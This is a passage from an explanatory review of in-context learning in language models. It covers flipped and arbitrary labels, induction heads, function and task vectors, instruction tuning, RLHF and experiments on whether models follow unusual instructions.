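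Accuracy with random labels was roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with about 350 million weights, beat guessing by around 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels was low in small models but rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

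Difficult tasks needed larger models. When Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights performed close to chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model with 540 billion weights performed well above chance.

The model's prior reconciles these findings. If the labels on film reviews are random, some examples support the usual meaning of "positive" and others contradict it. These roughly cancel, so the model relies on its prior, which is correct for film reviews. If the labels are "A" and "B", the prior favours neither assignment, so the model can learn it only from the pairings. If the labels are flipped, the pairings have to outweigh a strong prior. Ordinary labels should therefore be the easiest to learn, arbitrary ones harder and flipped ones hardest, which is the order Kossen and colleagues found.

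Recognition and learning aren't sharply distinct. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might connect abstract labels to a concept it has already learned, such as sentiment. For sentiment, it would then have to learn only which label means positive and which means negative.

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) made recognition harder by changing the inputs instead. They replaced some words according to a fixed code, so that "school" might always become "apple". In a control version, the replacements changed at random each time, so there was no code to learn. With 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 72.3% of coded Amazon reviews correctly and 64.7% of the control reviews. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1.

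The gaps were much smaller on other tasks. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, they ranged from −0.3 to 1.8 points across four models. The gap was no larger for the 70-billion-weight Llama than for the 8-billion one, whereas Pan and colleagues had found that larger models learned much more. Cracking a code may be a different skill from attaching new labels to readable text, so "task learning" may not be a single ability that grows with model size.

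### Recognition and learning inside the network

If the two abilities are distinct, damaging different parts of the network might impair one without the other. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for such a separation among *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They gave each head one score for recognition, based on how strongly its output points towards the label words as a group, and another for learning, based on how far its output favours the correct label over the others.

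They then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama3-8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels, right or wrong, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still usually answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

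The researchers had selected those heads for pushing the output towards label words, which makes the first result less surprising. Their tests with altered prompts are better evidence. When they scrambled the letters of the example inputs, which left no relationship to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, disabling the recognition heads did much less harm than before. The recognition heads were also fairly similar from one dataset to another, while the learning heads varied widely.

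Attention heads belong to *transformers*, the type of network behind GPT and Llama. Other designs, such as Mamba, compress the earlier text into a running summary. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two, all with about a billion weights. On 16 datasets that required understanding a passage, every model's accuracy depended on how many of the example labels were correct, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. When at most a quarter were correct, adding examples lowered the models' accuracy.

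All the models also improved when given examples with flipped labels and scored against those flipped labels. Their scores started low because a model with no examples gives the ordinary labels, which were marked wrong. The improvements show that even models of this size, transformers or not, respond to flipped labels, but they don't show that the models follow them reliably.

### Larger and newer models

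Few label tests cover recent large models. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a related experiment on models that process images as well as text. The researchers showed the models pictures that contradict what is normally true, such as a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, a model often answers "2".

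Giving the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL sixteen examples of the same kind of task, some with unusual pictures, raised its accuracy on unusual pictures by 27.2 points. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by only 2.9 points, so the examples did more than teach the answer format. On unusual pictures, the 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less. Shuffling the example labels hardly affected small models.

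This supports the link between model size and overriding a prior, though the examples encouraged the model to rely on the picture and didn't give any word a new meaning. The examples also couldn't supply a missing skill. When the model had to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, they helped for some numbers and hurt for others.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports the closest test on frontier models, covering GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models. A model reads a long random walk over a hidden layout, such as a line or a grid, and then has to use that layout in a new task. The frontier models did better than open-weight ones, especially when the layout was a line. This suggests that stronger models make better use of relationships set up in a prompt, but it doesn't show how readily they accept a new meaning for a familiar label. More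 capable models have also come out since.

### Labels that go against common usage

Suppose a company screens customer reviews for complaints and uses labels as medical tests do, with "positive" meaning "complaint found". An angry review should then be labelled "positive", but the usual meaning of the word makes the model more likely to answer "negative".

Defining a label in the prompt may not be enough to make a model use that definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of political categories with each definition attached to the wrong label. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers matched the new definitions 10.8% of the time and the original ones 55.8% of the time. On policy statements from party platforms, which had 49 categories, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%, and most of the other answers matched neither.

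Examples had more influence. Changing their labels redirected the models' predictions, and the models followed the reassigned definitions much more often when the examples agreed with them. A user who redefines a label should therefore relabel the examples too, because old examples can work against the new definition.

It is simpler to avoid the conflict by using "complaint" and "no complaint" in the prompt, then having ordinary software convert the answers to "positive" and "negative". If no natural name fits, "A" and "B" are a reasonable second choice. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned such labels faster than flipped ones, and equally well whichever label was assigned to which category. Pan and colleagues got better results with letters and numbers than with symbols such as "@". Meaningless labels still hurt performance, especially in small models. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) reports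 that Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-weight Llama were worse at applying written definitions when the labels had generic names like "LABEL_1".

If the labels can't be changed, the prompt will probably need many examples that all follow the new meaning. Examples that follow the old meaning do the most harm near the end of the prompt. When Kossen and colleagues switched between ordinary and flipped labels halfway through a prompt, the models favoured whichever rule came second, even after equal numbers of examples of each.

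The user should also test the prompt on cases where the usual and intended meanings lead to different answers, because a model can score well on other cases while ignoring the definition. Mishra and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing examples similar to each query, which raised Mistral-7B's score on reports of political violence from 0.55 to 0.77 out of 1. They then tried a simple program that used no language model and picked the most common label among the same examples. On the two tasks with large gains, it achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement without using any definitions.

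## How the network represents a prompted task

Researchers have found that, on simple tasks, a language model condenses the examples in its prompt into a pattern of network activity that represents the task. If they add this pattern while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model often does the task anyway. They found this by recording and changing the activity of open models, because comparing prompts with answers can't easily rule out that a model just copies the most common label from similar examples, which it could do without representing the task.

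### The residual stream and attention heads

A transformer represents each token as a *vector*, which is a list of numbers. The list has 1,024 numbers in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and several thousand in larger ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as:

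$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell}=\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1}+m_{\ell}+\sum_{j}a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell j}$ is what attention head $j$ adds in that layer. The other term, $m_{\ell}$, comes from a *multilayer perceptron*, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Because the network adds these contributions together, researchers can remove one, replace it or add a vector of their own, and see how the probabilities change.

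Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head compares the current position with each position so far and divides its attention among them, in shares that add up to 1. It copies information from each position in proportion to its share. If one position gets 70% of the attention and another gets 30%, the head's output is 0.7 times the information from the first plus 0.3 times that from the second. Training can shape both how a head divides its attention and what information it copies.

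### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head makes "sat" more likely. If each word is one token, this takes three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head at each position copies information about the previous token. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
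2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" looks for positions that came just after an earlier "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

If the model does output "sat", the same steps then favour "on".

The mechanism needs two layers because the vectors at "sat" and the second "cat" have nothing in common until the earlier head has done its copying, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They trained a two-layer transformer to recall labels from a list of items and found this arrangement in its weights. They proved that training could change the weights of a simplified version in only 19 independent ways, and found that the induction head needs only three of them.

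An induction head also works on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. But literal copying can't solve the capitals prompt. The last token there is a colon, and the earlier colons came before Tokyo, Nairobi and Oslo, so an induction head would favour one of those rather than Lima. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also match more loosely, continuing with something similar to what followed a similar token. They suggested that this might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

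Their evidence came from following 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

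### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues looked for activity that represents the task itself, whatever the query. They studied more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Their procedure for a task has six steps:

1. Collect few-shot prompts for the task that the model answers correctly.
2. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one query and keeps what the prompts share.
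3. Make prompts in which the example outputs are in shuffled order, so that "hot" might go with "small". Run the model on them, replacing one head's output with its average from step 2.
4. Score the head by how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer.
5. Repeat this for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest scores. The sum of their average outputs for the task is its *function vector*.
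6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contains only a query.

In symbols, the score of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with right answer $y$ is:

$$f(\tilde{p}\mid a:=\bar{a})[y]-f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

The first term is the probability of $y$ when the head's output is replaced with the average $\bar{a}$, and the second is the probability without the replacement. If they were 0.16 and 0.10, the head would score 0.06. A small fraction of the heads is enough to build the vector, and the researchers used 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2.

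The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks, with and without the function vector.

| Model | Query only | Query only, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. Accuracy on all queries would be lower. The low scores in the first column are unsurprising, since a bare word doesn't indicate which task to perform.

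The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence that began by asking what a word means, it gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the English-to-French vector, it gave "tous les jours" as the meaning of "daily".

To test whether function vectors only make certain words more likely, the researchers converted each vector directly into token probabilities. The vector for capitals gave high probabilities to Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. The researchers then built new vectors that made the same top 100 tokens most likely. On capitalising words, accuracy fell from 70.5% with the original vector to 5.7% with the new one. On naming capitals, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the likely tokens explain much more of a vector's effect on some tasks than on others. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when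 the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that they trigger further computation in the layers that follow.

Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the first country's capital and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result should make the model give the *last* country's capital. With this vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the combined task. The same method failed for giving the last word's antonym, where GPT-J was right 7% of the time with the vector and 25% with the examples.

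### Replacing the examples with one vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found much the same thing with a simpler method. Suppose the examples are "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" and the query is "Corn". They first run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum →". Partway through the layers, they save the whole vector at the final arrow and call it the *task vector*. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one. The second run does not include the examples, and the saved vector contains nothing about corn.

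With a task vector in place of examples, several models with up to 30 billion weights kept about 80% to 90% of their normal few-shot accuracy across 18 tasks. With neither examples nor a task vector, their accuracy was 10% to 20%. Task vectors made from different sets of examples for the same task were also close together, as they should be if they represent the task.

In a normal run, the last token can still attend to the examples directly, so the task vector might matter less than this suggests. Hendel and colleagues tested this by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector of another. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the vector came from the task of adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

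Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers. They note that harder tasks, such as multi-step arithmetic, may need more than one vector, and that they can't explain how the network forms or uses the vector. Todd and colleagues' tasks were nearly as simple, so neither study shows that a model represents a more complex request, such as one for a legal summary, in this way.

### Copying heads and task heads

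Induction heads and function-vector heads have each been proposed as the mechanism behind few-shot prompting. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took the 2% of heads with the highest scores for each kind. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But heads that scored high for one kind also tended to score fairly high for the other, which could make induction heads seem important when function-vector activity was responsible for the effect.

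When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy barely fell. In models with over a billion weights, the effect was about the same as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

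This comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers had selected them for improving few-shot answers, while they selected induction heads for where they look in random text. They did use different tasks for selecting the heads and for testing them, so the result isn't circular. (The recognition and learning heads that Yang and colleagues disabled come from yet another way of scoring heads.)

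Yin and Steinhardt trace most of their conflict with Olsson and colleagues to two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, induction heads affect that measure more than function-vector heads do. Both kinds of head help a model use earlier text, but few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads.

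The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads started as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do several jobs at once, though that would make it hard to explain why heads with little induction behaviour matter so much.

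Attention heads that respond to a prompted task can make the model less accurate at it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four examples of a made-up rule, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Some heads that were sensitive to the example labels pushed towards the right answer, and others pushed against it. Disabling the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and type of rule.

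The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4% on a task where guessing gives about 50%, so these models could barely do the task at first. One group of heads that opposed the right answer on the number rules supported it on antonyms, so the opposing heads aren't simply defective. Han-yu Wang also found a case where disabling the supporting heads hurt, disabling the opposing heads helped, and disabling both made almost no difference to the model's average preference for the right label. A group with little overall effect can therefore contain heads with strong effects that cancel out.

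### One vector per example

The experiments so far treat a prompt's examples as a group. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what each example contributes to the function vector. They used prompts with 3, 5 or 10 examples, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights.

First they computed the function vector of each prompt in the normal way, without averaging over prompts. Then they blocked the last token's access to all the examples except one, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. Finally, they looked for weights $w_i$ that would make the sum of these vectors as close as possible to the full one:

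$$v_{\text{full}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

The weights depended only on an example's place in the prompt and were the same for a whole batch of prompts, so the researchers couldn't adjust them to fit each prompt. The weighted sums still matched the full vectors very closely. Their mean *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was at least 0.925. On average, the sums also accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vectors.

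A close match in direction doesn't guarantee the same effect on behaviour, so Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed vectors to prompts without examples. This recovered most of the accuracy that the full vectors gave. A small check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* had already conjectured that task vectors are combinations of this kind.

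*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) made that conjecture about vectors taken from the final arrow, as in Hendel and colleagues' method, so the new result supports it only indirectly.

The sum loosely resembles Bayesian updating, where each example adds its own term to the log odds. The difference is that a head's attention shares always add up to 1, so an extra example reduces the share left for the rest of the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that later examples also repeat much of what the vector already contains, which could help explain why each one adds less than the last.

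### How attention shifts to the clearest examples

Wang and colleagues also tested whether function-vector heads attend less to examples that fit more than one task. If the task is to give a verb's past tense, for instance, "put: put" could also be an example of copying the word, but "walk: walked" could not. The researchers mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples at a ratio of about two to one and measured how the heads divided their attention.

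They also ran a version of the model in which information couldn't pass between examples. Normally, a later example's vectors can include information about earlier examples, because attention heads work at every position, not just the last. Blocking this shows what the heads do when they have to process each example separately.

In one past-tense test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the examples could not exchange information, these three got 32% of the attention that went to examples, close to the 30% an even split would give. In the normal model, they got 61%. On some other tasks, the attention heads favoured unambiguous examples even without this exchange, and allowing it strengthened the preference.

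In prompts without ambiguous examples, the heads mostly favoured the latest examples, and exchanging information spread attention more evenly. The sharp preference for certain examples appeared only when some were more informative than others.

Exchanging information could improve the function vector by changing where the heads look or what they copy. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took each part from either the normal model or the one with isolated examples, which gives four combinations. Let $F(\text{look},\text{copy})$ be the accuracy that the resulting vector produces, with 1 for the normal model and 0 for the isolated one. The contribution of where the heads look is then:

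$$\phi_{\text{look}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

In a made-up example, accuracy is 40% for $F(0,0)$, 55% for $F(1,0)$, 45% for $F(0,1)$ and 62% for $F(1,1)$. Where the heads look contributes 16 points of the 22-point gain, and the matching formula for what they copy gives the other 6. In the real experiments, changes in where the heads looked usually contributed more, and helped more consistently, than changes in what they copied, which sometimes made the vector worse.

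Wang and colleagues tested the common theory that a model gives most weight to the examples that resemble the query. They found that on most of the tasks they tested, the other examples determined which example got the most weight, though the query mattered more for capitalisation. Attention heads compare the last token with earlier tokens, and the researchers computed the last token's side of that comparison from altered prompts. When they replaced the query, the heads usually attended less to the examples overall. When they replaced the examples with ones from an unrelated task, attention moved from the unambiguous examples to the ambiguous ones, and the function vector usually became much less effective.

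### Instructions and examples use different heads

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals set the same task, so they might produce the same function vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 50 simple tasks, mainly with Llama models of 3 or 8 billion weights.

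An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the researchers needed another kind of uninformative prompt to score the heads. They tried random token sequences to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages of real text, and instructions for other tasks. All three methods identified similar heads, and the researchers averaged the scores. They had a larger Llama model write the instructions and used the five that worked best for each task.

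Instructions did yield working function vectors. Adding these vectors to a prompt with only a query raised accuracy from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. This surprised Davidson and colleagues. People can word an instruction in many ways, so the researchers had expected the activity to be too diffuse to capture with a few attention heads.

The top heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different, however. The two lists of 20 shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The top heads for examples also had much higher scores, so the work of inferring a task from an instruction seems to be spread over more of the network.

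Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and recording their activity with the other. The vectors usually worked better when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded the activity with examples than the other way around. The researchers conclude that the heads for instructions play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

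Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the choice of layer seems to have been poor. The gain could come from instructions and examples providing different information, or from two vectors changing the model's activations more than one does. For some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. The experiment therefore only partly supports the common practice of using instructions and examples together.

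Post-training made instruction vectors more effective, which fits the fact that base models can learn from examples but often don't follow instructions. Post-training didn't change how many heads the two lists shared. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the gains came from fine-tuning on sample answers and from training on people's preferences, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also worked in several base models, nearly as well as in the models they came from, but they hardly helped the base Llama-3.2 models. So some base models can already carry out a task once the vector is present, but lack a reliable way to produce it from an instruction.

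*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) also found, using a different method, that instructions and examples work differently. The researchers had base models sort sentences into five emotions and measured how well the vectors for the five groups separated inside the network. Examples improved the separation in the vectors of the sentence itself, from the early and middle layers on, but an instruction did not. At the last token, both improved the separation, but examples improved it more.

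With five examples or fewer, the models were less accurate than with an instruction, even though their internal vectors separated the emotions better. Accuracy with five examples ranged from under 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the prompt contained, while the separation barely changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly arise when the network converts its final vector into a word, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model failed to distinguish the emotions.

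### The same task in a different format

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that instructions and examples might share a representation that their method missed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for a representation shared across prompt formats. They tested seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. The few-shot prompts used open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

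Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. Todd and colleagues had found that the vectors worked across 20 prompt templates, but those templates differed only in details such as the wording before each input and the punctuation between input and output.

One test shows what the difference does. The prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the query "salty". Without any added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each format:

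- The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points.
- The vector from French prompts mainly raised "su" and "dou", which begin French words for "sweet".
- The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format start with one.

These vectors represent something like "antonym, as a multiple-choice answer" and not the idea of an antonym alone.

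Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and summed their outputs to make *concept vectors*. All three antonym concept vectors favoured "sweet", raising it by 35 to 54 points. At most 4 of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors, and in the two largest models the overlap was 0 and 1.

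Concept vectors could strengthen a task that was already in the prompt, but they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. The heads that best identify a relation across formats are therefore mostly different from the ones that make the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set of heads may recognise the relation while the other produces the answer, or that the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

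## What a written instruction adds to examples

An instruction can specify a task without examples, but only if the model treats it as a description of what to do. Base models often don't, which is why GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing with more requests. GPT-3 also did much worse without examples than with them on tasks such as reading comprehension. Developers changed this by further training models on instructions paired with suitable answers.

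### Training on tasks phrased as instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, called this method *instruction tuning*. They started with a base model of 137 billion weights and 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its items into requests. Up to three templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They then trained the model to predict the dataset's answer to each request and named the result FLAN.

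To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task. For each test, they trained a separate model and left the group being tested out of its instruction tuning. Without any examples in its prompt, FLAN outscored zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use the template that worked best on separate development data.

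Instruction tuning helped much less when the task was to finish a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks, presumably because an instruction is redundant when the task is already to continue the text. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

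They also trained versions of FLAN without instructions, to see whether practice on many tasks was enough. One version trained only on inputs and outputs. It did much worse than FLAN when tested with instructions, which is unsurprising because it had never trained on any. The other trained with the name of the task and dataset before each input. It also did much worse than FLAN, even when tested with names in the same format, which is better evidence that the instructions themselves helped.

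Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reached a similar result with a much smaller model. They asked other researchers to contribute prompts in varied styles, and 36 people did. Their model, T0, had 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. It matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task it hadn't trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset also made the results vary less with a prompt's wording. The researchers declined to say why prompts help, because earlier work had questioned whether the meaning of a prompt mattered.

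### Training on what people prefer

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had mostly built to be easy to score. InstructGPT learned from requests that customers had typed into an OpenAI website and from others that about 40 contractors wrote. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the first stage of fine-tuning used written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and their rankings were used to train the *reward model*, which scores answers. The final stage used about 31,000 prompts.

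The reward model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the probability is 73%. The scores are only estimates of what people want, and a model can find answers that score well without being good. The final stage therefore penalizes the model for moving too far from the one the first stage produced.

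When contractors compared answers from the largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Contractors even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

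The kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million items from the FLAN data, and did the same with the T0 data. Roughly 70% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT's first-stage model, trained on only about 13,000 written answers, to either of these. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison favours the InstructGPT data, because the test prompts came from the same source. Most of the judges had also supplied the training data, though newly hired contractors had similar preferences.

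### Instructions that worked for the wrong reason

A model can do well after an instruction without using its meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Suppose the texts are "The museum opened a second building in May" and "The museum has more than one building". The researchers wrote more than 30 templates, which could join two such texts with:

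- a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that"
- a misleading one, such as "Is that grammatically correct?"
- an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long
- nothing at all.

With 16 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well when the added text was misleading or irrelevant as when it was a proper instruction. It did worse with only the examples. The smaller models, which were mostly fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples rather than prompted, also learned as fast with irrelevant text as with proper instructions.

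T0++, a version of T0 trained on more tasks, produced the most striking result because it had no examples to rely on. It scored 78% with both a proper instruction and the question about grammar. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged the grammar would have given the same answer every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still made some use of the instruction's meaning, since its average scores differed between the kinds of template.

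The answer words had a larger effect than the instruction. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered a small fine-tuned model's median accuracy after 32 examples by 22 points. Models often learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) found that people do well with irrelevant instructions, contrary to what Webson and Pavlick had assumed. With a template that inserted a remark about Middle English grammar between the texts, people scored 79% on the inference task, GPT-4 75% and T0++ 83%. People, like models, apparently recognize the inference task from two related texts and a choice between "yes" and "no", so it isn't unusual for a model to ignore an irrelevant remark.

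Most of the models responded to misleading instructions differently from people. The researchers chose texts for which the literal question and the inference task had opposite answers. People mostly answered the literal question, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. When the template asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, every person answered that question, but GPT-4 did the inference task every time.

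Whether newer models follow an unusual instruction depends heavily on their size. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave post-trained Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks with unusual instructions: choose a wrong option, name the opposite sentiment or give twice the correct number. They measured how often a model still gave the correct answer under the unusual instruction, counting only questions it had answered correctly under the normal one. On a reading test for schoolchildren, this failure rate was 95.7% for the model with 0.8 billion weights and 4.2% for the one with 27 billion. On two science tests, it fell from 80% and 71% in the smaller model to about 1% in the larger one.

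Larger models weren't always better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-weight model failed to double its answer more often than the 9-billion-weight one did. For multiple choice and sentiment, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so the models couldn't reason first. A small model might do better if it could write out its reasoning.

Post-training may cause some of these failures. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against common training habits, includes requests for deliberately wrong answers because they are rare in post-training data. Training on thousands of questions paired with correct answers may lead a model to give a correct answer even when the instruction asks for a wrong one.

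### An instruction as a prior over tasks

That expectation is the prior in the Bayesian formula for inferring a task from examples. An instruction can change the prior before any examples are given. Nguyen and colleagues use this to work out how many examples an instruction is worth. The number depends on two properties.

*Specificity* is how little the instruction leaves open if it concerns the right task. Asking for a report written "as an accountant" leaves a lot open, while a step-by-step procedure leaves little. *Reliability* is the probability $p$ that the instruction concerns the right task at all. An instruction might be out of date, for example, or meant for another job. Together they give this prior:

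$$P(T)=p\,Q_{\text{instr}}(T)+(1-p)\,Q_0(T)$$

$Q_{\text{instr}}$ is the distribution of tasks if the instruction is relevant, and $Q_0$ is the distribution with no instruction. An instruction for the wrong task therefore provides no information, and the model should use $Q_0$ instead.

No one can read either property off an ordinary sentence, so Nguyen and colleagues study a task in which they can set both. The task consists of $d$ hidden numbers, $w_1,\dots,w_d$. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the output is:

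$$y=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\text{noise}$$

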